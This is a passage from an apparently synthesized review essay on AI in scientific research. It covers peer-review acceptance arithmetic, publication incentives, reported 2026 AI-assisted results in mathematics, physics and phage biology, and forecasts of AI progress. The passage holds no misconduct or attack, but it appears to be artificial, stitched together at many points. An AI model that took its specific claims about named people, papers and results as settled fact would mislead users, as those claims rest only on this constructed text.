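$$\frac{0.8\,g}{0.8\,g + 0.1\,(1-g)}$$

When half of submissions are good, the share of accepted papers that are good is $0.40/0.45$, or 89%. When a tenth of submissions are good, the share falls to $0.08/0.17$, or 47%, so more than half of published papers are poor even though the reviewers are as accurate as before. To get back to 89%, they would have to accept only about 1.1% of poor papers, instead of 10%, while still accepting 80% of good ones.

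Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere. If each journal independently has a 10% chance of accepting a poor paper, one sent to five journals in turn has a $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, chance of getting into one of them. Gartenberg and colleagues found a hint of this among the papers that *Organization Science* had rejected. Those with AI scores over 70% were more likely to appear in another journal than those under 15% (1.9% against 0.8%), though never in a selective one, and the 1.9% is only about eight papers.

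Automated review would be cheaper, but it could make the problem worse. The AI Scientist's reviewer accepted 52% of rejected papers. If a reviewer accepted poor papers at that rate, along with every good one, and a tenth of submissions were good, fewer than a fifth of accepted papers would be good. Human reviewers are also turning to AI. More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show some sign of AI use, and AI-written reviews focus more on theory and less on data, which is where the NHANES papers go wrong. So far, Gartenberg and colleagues have found no sign that such reviews change editors' decisions.

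### Is AI to blame, or the rewards for publishing?

These studies reveal little about what AI scientist systems can understand. Most of the papers seem to come from people who chose the question, used AI to write, code or search a dataset, and decided that the result was worth submitting. A weak NHANES paper may show only that its author wanted a publication. None of the studies separates papers by autonomous systems from the rest. Preprint servers and journals would first have to record which steps a person carried out, and keep the traces so that someone could check.

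Many scientists think the underlying problem is how universities and funders reward publication. The neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth makes this case in *AI won't fix a broken system*. Using a borrowed comparison, he likens speeding up research with AI to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

Gartenberg and colleagues tested part of this idea. Since 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas has ranked business schools by how much they publish in a short list of journals, which includes *Organization Science*. The researchers matched each of 48 schools that had strongly increased their output in those journals after the ranking appeared with a school that had published about as much beforehand but increased its output less.

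After ChatGPT came out, monthly submissions grew by about 0.1 more per school at responsive schools than at others, or roughly one extra paper per school a year. All the extra papers had AI scores above 15%. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the effect was about a third smaller, and the increase in papers with scores over 70% was no longer statistically significant. The researchers warn that responsiveness is a noisy measure of a school's incentives, but the finding suggests that rewards affect how people use AI.

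Rewards can't fully explain the growth in papers, because universities were counting papers long before 2022, but writing a paper has since become faster. Suppose an author considers a publication worth 1,000 hours of work, and a weak paper has a 3% chance of acceptance. Writing it is worthwhile only if it takes less than 30 hours. Cutting the writing time from 200 hours to 20 would therefore make it worthwhile, even with the same reward and chance of acceptance. Better models could reduce the time further without improving the papers, so the number of weak papers could grow even if AI made no progress in understanding science.

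## Reported discoveries in mathematics, physics and biology

Publication counts give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as another paper on vitamin D and depression, so we have to look at particular results to find out what AI can do at its best. In 2026, people working with AI reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a formula for how gluons interact, a previously undescribed enzyme system in viruses and a quantum theory of gravity. People chose the question in every case. The cases differ in how people can check the answer and in who, if anyone, now understands it.

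### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a good estimate of how many there are up to any number $x$:

$$\mathrm{li}(x) = \int_0^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}$$

Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the example of the first million numbers. They contain 78,498 primes, and the estimate is 78,627. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of such errors to the zeta function, which is both a sum over the whole numbers and a product over the primes $p$:

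$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

These formulas work only when the real part of $s$ is above 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. Riemann proposed that wherever the extended function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, the real part of $s$ is exactly 1/2. If so, then for any $x$ above 2,657 the error in the estimate is less than

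$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

For the first million numbers this limit is about 550, and the actual error is 129.

Gauss's estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is slightly too high for every large $x$ that anyone has checked, but in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is too low infinitely often. The first such place that mathematicians know of is near $10^{316}$, which is too large to reach by counting primes.

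On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The same method proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge built on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Roughly, Stepanov wanted to show that certain equations have only so many solutions in a finite number system. He constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree $D$ can't have more than $D$ zeros, counting repeats, so if there are $N$ solutions and each counts $m$ times,

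$$N m \le D \quad \text{and therefore} \quad N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

If a polynomial of degree 12 has a triple zero at every solution, for example, there are at most four solutions. To make the zeros repeat, Stepanov had to control the polynomial's derivatives, and that technique doesn't carry over to whole numbers.

Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of $X$, one of the quantities in the argument. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". So Alpöge supplied at least one of the main ideas, and Claude did much of the rest.

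Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks the proof using basic rules of logic. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the files and announced the next day that every step was valid.

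Lean checks that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. That is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement takes only a few lines however long the proof is. Mathematicians could therefore know that the proof was right before anyone had read it.

A team of mathematicians has since shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines. Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours a day would need about five months to finish that version and 97 years to finish the original.

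### Does a proof that nobody has read explain anything?

The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He pointed to the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976, many mathematicians were dissatisfied. Thurston thought they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that their unease had little to do with doubts about the result.

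As a young man he proved a series of important theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the field, partly because his papers were hard to follow and partly because they thought he would soon solve everything in it. He took this as a warning. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and that field grew.

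By Thurston's standard, the Riemann proof has so far achieved much less than its conclusion suggests. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Understanding AI reports that the proof is so long, broad and rough that no one can yet say whether it contains ideas mathematicians can use elsewhere.

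One reply is that a proof this hard must contain new ideas, regardless of who can understand them. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like this one because they are fairly sure solving them will take "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between distant areas. Generations of mathematicians had tried the ideas they knew, and if those ideas weren't enough, a correct proof must contain something they lacked.

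The reply holds only if they lacked an idea, and they might have lacked patience instead. Appel and Haken relied largely on methods that others had developed, and used a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases. A proof that began as 250,000 pages could also owe much of its success to sheer labour. The compression to 76,000 lines counts somewhat against this, because it suggests that most of the original length was unnecessary. Alpöge's substitute for Stepanov's derivatives also sounds like a new idea, though he credits it to himself, not Claude.

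Thurston's view is compatible with this reply. The proof may contain ideas that would change number theory, but they can't change how people think until someone extracts them.

A function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936 can be used to test whether a person or a machine has understood the argument. It shares the zeta function's main symmetry but isn't a product over the primes, and some of its zeros lie off Riemann's line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail at some step when applied to this function, and someone who understands the proof should be able to say which step and why. Mathematicians could put this question to Alpöge, to Claude or to anyone who has studied the shorter version. A clear answer would be better evidence of understanding than running the proof through the checker again.

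Nobody was surprised that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but four days later OpenAI released a surprising result about the time needed to multiply two $n \times n$ tables of numbers. The school method takes about $n^3$ steps, so doubling $n$ makes the job take eight times as long. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the AI-generated proof shows that it is 9/4, so doubling $n$ multiplies the work by about 4.8. Outside researchers have proved for themselves that a method this fast exists, which suggests that people can already follow that half of the result.

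Human attention may come to limit how many AI results are understood. In October OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once. The mathematician Peter Woit, in *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026), called the release a "slopocalypse". Correct new proofs add something true and new, so they aren't slop in that sense, but the relevant specialists can't absorb 706 of them quickly. Proofs that nobody ever reads will be like the unused bricks in Forscher's story.

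### A formula for gluons

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei. To predict how they scatter off one another, physicists calculate a quantity called an amplitude. The textbook method adds up one diagram for each way the gluons can interact. The number of diagrams grows quickly, from 25 for five gluons to 220 for six and 2,485 for seven.

Sometimes almost all the terms in a gluon amplitude cancel. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor studied small cases and guessed a one-line formula for the amplitude that works for any number of gluons when exactly two of them spin the opposite way from the rest. Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it two years later. When only one gluon spins the opposite way, there is a standard argument that the simplest part of the amplitude is zero.

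Andrew Strominger of Harvard, Alex Lupsasca of OpenAI and two colleagues were studying an exception to the standard argument, which fails when the gluons' directions line up in a special way. This can happen only if the momenta are complex numbers or if spacetime has two dimensions of time, so no experiment can measure these amplitudes directly. The physicists had worked out cases with up to six gluons by hand, but the expressions quickly became unmanageable.

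Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Strominger chose the problem because several people had failed to solve it but understood it well enough to state it clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A more powerful model inside OpenAI then proved it in 12 hours. The physicists needed another week to work through the proof, confirm its calculations by hand and write it up.

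They could also test the formula against what physicists already knew. As one gluon's energy falls towards zero, for example, the amplitude must approach the amplitude for the remaining gluons multiplied by a known factor. The preprint *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* reports that the formula passes this test and several others. These tests are what-if questions about the formula itself, and most wrong guesses would have failed them.

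Lupsasca called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI, which gives the system a little too much credit. Physicists had already noticed the most surprising part, an exception to the standard argument, and had calculated the small cases. The model's first contribution was to get from small cases to a general formula, as Parke and Taylor had done. But their formula is one of the best known in the field, and Strominger said his own group might never have found the model's.

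This case also contributed the most to human understanding. Four physicists have worked through the argument by hand, which nobody has yet done for the full Riemann proof. Krenn and colleagues proposed that a machine shows understanding when it can pass that understanding on to an expert. Here the experts had to spend a week analyzing the solution, so they supplied part of the explanation themselves.

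A larger project in October 2026 divided the work in a similar way. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to extend a 1998 method by Martin Lüscher for putting certain particles on a lattice, a grid that makes a quantum theory mathematically well defined. Craig proposed the strategy and revised it with the model and outside experts, and the model led the final proof. Woit thinks much more human effort went into writing this 123-page preprint than into the mathematics that OpenAI released the same day. As far as Woit knows, Craig had never written a paper on lattice theories. AI may let scientists take on problems outside their speciality, but they are then least able to judge the part of the work the model did. Craig partly addressed this by having the model check some of the work in Lean.

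### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in the DNA of unusually large bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists gave only high-level direction, according to the company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they thought agents might help. Standard programs search DNA databases for features that someone has specified in advance, so they miss unexpected ones. A human expert can notice those, but can't read billions of sequences.

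The researchers chose to look for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against phages, and biologists use them as laboratory tools. The agents, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, had to search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around these enzymes. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports from the preprint that the search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

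SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes how a supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just before the genes of one unusual group of enzymes. The brief did not mention repeats. The second agent loaded the DNA as plain text and wrote that it could see an array of repeats by eye. It counted the repeats, measured their spacing, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report.

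This is a small but real example of research judgement. The phage agents had a broad request to look for something new, and one recognised an oddity that the request didn't describe. By contrast, in the free-exploration test of invented worlds, only one of twelve models discovered anything when nobody had asked it to investigate.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and an array with 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat. CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, also has an array of repeats, but its repeats are about 30 DNA letters apart, compared with 120 to 220 in ART. ART also lacks the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR.

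The array is clearly no accident. In random DNA, a particular 12-letter sequence has a one in $4^{12}$ chance, or about one in 17 million, of appearing at a given position, and the array contains several evenly spaced copies. The agents found this pattern, but it still needs an explanation.

Anthropic's biologists then took over and found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of separate short RNAs. These made up as much as 8% of a *Staphylococcus* phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, according to data another group had published. That suggests the RNAs are useful to the phage. The team hasn't yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs.

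The history of CRISPR shows that people can find a pattern long before they can explain it. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues noticed the repeats in 1987. In 2005 three groups reported that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested a defence. Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues tested this in 2007. Bacteria became resistant to a phage when the researchers added matching DNA to the array, and lost the resistance when they removed it. This was an explanation in Woodward's sense, because the researchers changed the DNA and showed that resistance depended on it. The editing tool followed in 2012. No one has done an equivalent experiment on ART, which might mean deleting the array from a phage and seeing how the infection changes.

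Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, but many biologists thought this was premature. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who said that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the geneticist Aaron Engelhart calls the results very interesting but preliminary. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". These views are compatible. The agents found a promising lead in less than a day, but nobody can yet say what would happen if some part of the suspected mechanism were different.

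### Who found the repeats first?

Some of ART was already in the literature. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described such an enzyme in a phage called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that codes for no protein. Anthropic says its new contribution is recognising that this stretch contains repeats and forms a system with the enzyme and its partner gene.

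Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had found this too. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first identified the enzymes in 2022, and his group found the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He says they used the same published phage data that Claude found. His group had published none of this, but he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

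Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre says he can't show that the company took his work. He thinks it likelier that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR editing.

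The trace is evidence against simple copying because it shows an agent noticing the repeats in raw DNA. Yoon and colleagues also attributed this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But the trace can't rule out that a partial memory led the model to that stretch, and it doesn't show how the researchers arrived at the brief. To check that, outsiders would need the exact instructions, any earlier versions and the results of earlier searches.

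If Mestre's dates are right and nothing leaked, the episode was an accidental rediscovery test, which the agents passed. In 21.5 hours they would have found a pattern that a specialist group had spotted over several years but not yet published. The finding would then be less new but more credible, because two groups would have reached it independently.

### A quantum theory of gravity

General relativity describes gravity, and quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. When physicists combine them in the usual way, some calculations give infinite answers that standard methods can't remove. On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist affiliated with Stanford who also works at OpenAI, posted a preprint proposing another way to combine them. He had worked on it with GPT-6 Astra for several months, using about 400 million tokens.

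Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* outlines the method, which starts with two events, one after the other, such as two flashes of light. Light spreading out from the first and light converging on the second enclose a region of spacetime called a causal diamond. Chandrasekaran first solves Einstein's equations on the edge of this region, then turns the result into a quantum theory.

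In Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he says that in such work he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while AI agents develop calculations, try alternatives and review arguments. He also says that a person has to judge whether a result is legitimate or relevant when formal tools can't check the work.

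One of the preprint's main results is a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Expanding the same answer in powers of the gravitational constant gives an infinity. A much simpler calculation shows how both can be true. For a small positive number $g$,

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{dk}{(1+k)(1+gk)} = \frac{\ln(1/g)}{1-g}$$

When $g$ is 0.01, this is about 4.65. But expanding the expression in powers of $g$ before integrating produces an infinite first term, $\int_0^\infty dk/(1+k)$.

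The same example shows why a finite answer isn't enough. Replacing $1/(1+gk)$ with $e^{-gk}$ also removes the infinity, but gives about 4.08 instead of 4.65. Something else, such as a symmetry or a measurement, has to determine which is right.

General relativity has a suitable symmetry, since its laws don't depend on the choice of coordinates. But according to a critic described in iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), the preprint takes this requirement as an axiom. It doesn't prove that any consistent theory satisfies all its axioms, or that solving the classical equations this way leads to only one quantum theory.

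Chandrasekaran also recovers several results that physicists already had. They include Einstein's equations at low energies and the formula for a black hole's entropy, a measure of how many microscopic states it could be in:

$$S = \frac{k_B c^3 A}{4 G \hbar}$$

Here $A$ is the area of the black hole's horizon, and the other symbols are constants. РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* adds that a small correction to this formula matches one that Ashoke Sen had derived by another method. Failing these tests would count heavily against a theory, but passing them doesn't distinguish it from its rivals. Strominger, the physicist in the gluon case, and Cumrun Vafa derived the entropy formula for certain black holes from string theory in 1996. The correction to the formula is far too small to measure. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, it is a few hundred in units of $k_B$, while the main term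 is about $10^{77}$.

Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), which appeared five days before the preprint, explains that predicting an observation counts for more than explaining one already made. Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit after the fact, but it predicted the bending of starlight before observers tested it in 1919. The preprint covers only empty space, relies on one step that it describes as heuristic, and predicts nothing anyone can currently measure. It also has no Lean proof to check.

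Some physicists quickly dismissed the preprint. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London thinks it solves none of the serious problems. Woit called it worthless and a publicity stunt for OpenAI. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist in Chicago, objected that it contains no testable hypothesis and overlaps with earlier work. Oppenheim has a rival theory, which is a reason to weigh his arguments and not just his verdict. He also asked Claude to review the preprint, and it listed more than ten problems. That list needs checking too, because AI referees in Ahmad's study objected even to most of the corrected drafts.

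The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more favourable, writing that the preprint contains an enormous amount of work that would once have taken years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised Chandrasekaran's courage in pursuing what others think impossible. Kajuri may well be right about the amount of work, but neither work nor courage shows that a theory is true.

The preprint is best read as an unconfirmed proposal. Calling it slop would be premature, since specialists haven't had time to work through 54 pages of unfamiliar mathematics. But some have reason to be wary. In late 2025 *Physics Letters B* published a paper based on an idea from GPT-5, and Oppenheim concluded after some study that the idea was wrong. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit quotes Oppenheim as expecting many more papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct.

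### Cheap checks and slow ones

The four results have passed very different kinds of check:

| Result | What has passed a check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Every step of the proof, by computer | Which ideas make it work, and where else they apply |
| Gluon formula | The proof, by hand, and agreement with known limits | Whether it helps with amplitudes that experiments can measure |
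| Phage enzyme system | The repeats are there, and the array gives rise to short RNAs | What the system does, and whether the enzyme is active |
| Quantum gravity | Agreement with some known results | Whether the theory is consistent, and whether nature follows it |

An AI system that makes many mistakes can still produce reliably true results if its output can be checked easily and completely. A proof checker rejects every wrong step, so a system can try thousands of approaches and keep only what passes. Correct proofs are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because the checker supplies some of the judgement that a human mathematician would need.

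Phage biology and quantum gravity have no checker like Lean. Biologists must delete genes and grow viruses to learn what ART does, and each round takes far longer than running Lean. Experiments on quantum gravity may not be possible for decades. A system can therefore produce patterns and consistent equations faster than anyone can test which of them explain something. Good performance on solved physics problems doesn't remove this difficulty, because those results can be checked against known answers.

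Each result was also made public because it succeeded. Failed attempts go unreported, so readers can't tell from an announcement whether a company solved the only problem it tried or just one out of 200. Benchmarks such as *OpenProblemBench* avoid this bias by fixing their list of open problems in advance.

Selection has different effects in mathematics and biology. A proof found after 199 failures is as valid as one found on the first attempt, so selection affects only what we can infer from the proof about the system's ability. In a search through biological data, selection can also make a coincidence look like a discovery. If each of the 3,564 families in the phage search had a one in 1,000 chance of looking remarkable by coincidence, the agents would find three or four remarkable families on average even if there were nothing to discover. The repeats in ART are too regular to be a coincidence,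 but a subtler pattern would need to be tested on other data.

In each of these cases, at least one author works for the company that built the model. These authors have early access to the best systems and enough computing power to use them fully, so it isn't surprising that they were first. They also have good reason to announce successes. Their announcements would be more informative if they listed every problem the company gave its system, how long the system ran and what it produced. For the phage search, that would include how many of the other 18 reports described something real, something already known or nothing at all.

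## Trends and forecasts, and what a step change would look like

In 2025, The AI Scientist could get a mediocre paper past workshop reviewers. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Steady improvement can produce sudden results, so the gap between these two may not be a step change, even though it looks like one. To tell which it was, researchers need to know which underlying capabilities were improving, and how fast.

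### How steady gains can look sudden

Suppose a research project has 20 steps and fails if any of them fails. If each step independently succeeds with probability $p$, the whole project succeeds with probability $p^{20}$. That is 36% when each step is 95% reliable and 82% when each is 99% reliable. If the error rate per step halves every year, the project's chances change like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
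|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 16% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 steps succeed | 3% | 19% | 44% | 67% | 82% |

Someone who sees only finished projects would report a breakthrough around the third year, but they could have predicted it by measuring the individual steps.

The steps in a real project aren't independent, and a good researcher goes back to fix mistakes. If a system that gets 95% of steps right catches and repairs half of its errors, each step is in effect 97.5% reliable, and the chance of finishing rises from 36% to 60%. The models in Zhang's invented worlds missed most of their own physics mistakes, so better self-checking alone could make whole projects succeed much more often.

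In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a test gives credit for a sum only when every digit is right, one error means failure, as in the 20-step project. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, performance rose smoothly with model size.

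Later work suggests that a jump in a score may or may not reflect a jump in ability. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that their clock-arithmetic network had been building its general rule gradually, well before its accuracy on new questions shot up. But in 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even with smooth scoring, performance on some tasks stayed near chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved.

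Such jumps can still matter despite Schaeffer's point. One wrong step invalidates a proof, and researchers often care about the all-or-nothing result. But if someone could have calculated a jump from the reliability of the steps, it follows the earlier trend and isn't a step change.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. The best fit to those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

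That looks like a break in the trend in 2024, but several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well. So the test shows that progress sped up, but not whether it did so suddenly. The fourth measure, which allows a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. That may be because developers haven't trained models for these conditions, or because the measure has only a year of data from before reasoning models.

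One of the accelerating measures was the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon means that a model can replace about four hours of human work, with a 50% chance of success. A METR researcher warned in a note (METR, 2026) that people often misread the figure as the length of time a model can work alone.

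The figure is also imprecise. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At METR's estimated doubling times of roughly four to seven months, the interval covers 15 to 26 months of progress, which is too wide for a single score to show whether the pace has changed.

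METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 drew on much better data. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers had access to training records, results from unreleased models, and about 15 members of staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

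METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that about 80% of it comes from using AI in the research itself, mostly as an assistant to people. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave those polls very little weight, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

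The public can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a reasonable motive, but withholding the evidence leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR also notes that the estimate could be too high, because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

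In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. The unreleased internal models fill in the gaps and show a faster climb instead. If a company improves steadily but releases only some of its models, outsiders will see sudden jumps.

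If METR is right, the doubling is a change of pace that few expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. But METR measured how fast models improve at well-specified tasks, and nobody has made a comparable measurement of research judgement.

### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so that estimate was off by 28 years.

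Todd himself had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

He blames part of the error on how he read test scores. When a model improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Using odds instead of percentages makes this clearer:

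$$\text{odds} = \frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}}$$

If the odds of a right answer double at regular intervals, a score of 2% becomes 4%, then 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. The early gains are easy to overlook, and the later ones look like leaps even though the odds are still doubling at the same rate.

The shape of the curve made the miss look larger, but progress was also much faster than Todd expected. From 40% to 94%, the odds rose about 23-fold, doubling roughly every two months, while his forecast had implied a doubling every six to eight months. He had been unsure whether the quicker pace that began in 2024 would last, and had often guessed halfway between that pace and the older trend.

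Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics, improvement on problems with known answers carried over to open problems surprisingly quickly. This is the best evidence in the review that benchmark progress can turn into discovery, but it covers only questions that people had already asked. None of the predictions Todd scored was about whether AI would find good questions of its own.

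### Speed without judgement

Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and therefore easy to train on. Choosing a research question is harder to train for because the reward may arrive very late.

*Terence Tao*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the mathematician, uses the history of astronomy to show how late the evidence for a theory can arrive. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543, but he kept circular orbits, and his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. A system rewarded for accurate predictions in the 1540s would therefore have stayed with Ptolemy's model. Copernicus's theory also implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves around the Sun, but astronomers didn't measure such a shift until 1838.

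Rewarding elegance instead would not have been safe either. Kepler proposed a theory that he thought was beautiful but that was wrong, in which the regular solids, such as the cube, fitted between the planets' spheres. He had noticed that there were exactly five regular solids and five gaps between the six known planets.

Research judgement can be trained to some extent, since Bao and colleagues' small model learned to predict which hypotheses scientists found more novel. But it learned from opinions, which are available immediately, rather than from which ideas proved right or useful. Extra speed is also of limited use without judgement. If one project in 50 addresses a question worth answering, a system that works twice as fast will finish twice as many good projects but also twice as many of the rest, and someone has to sort through them all.

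### Forecasts and the reasons behind them

Jeff Clune expects a period of slop, followed by systems far better at science than people. He thinks some of The AI Scientist's ideas were truly creative, but that it struggled to carry them out. If he is right about that, ordinary gains in reliability could bring the second phase, as they do in the 20-step project. Maria Liakata, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London also quoted in Scientific American, expects people and agents to keep working together, with people scrutinising the results.

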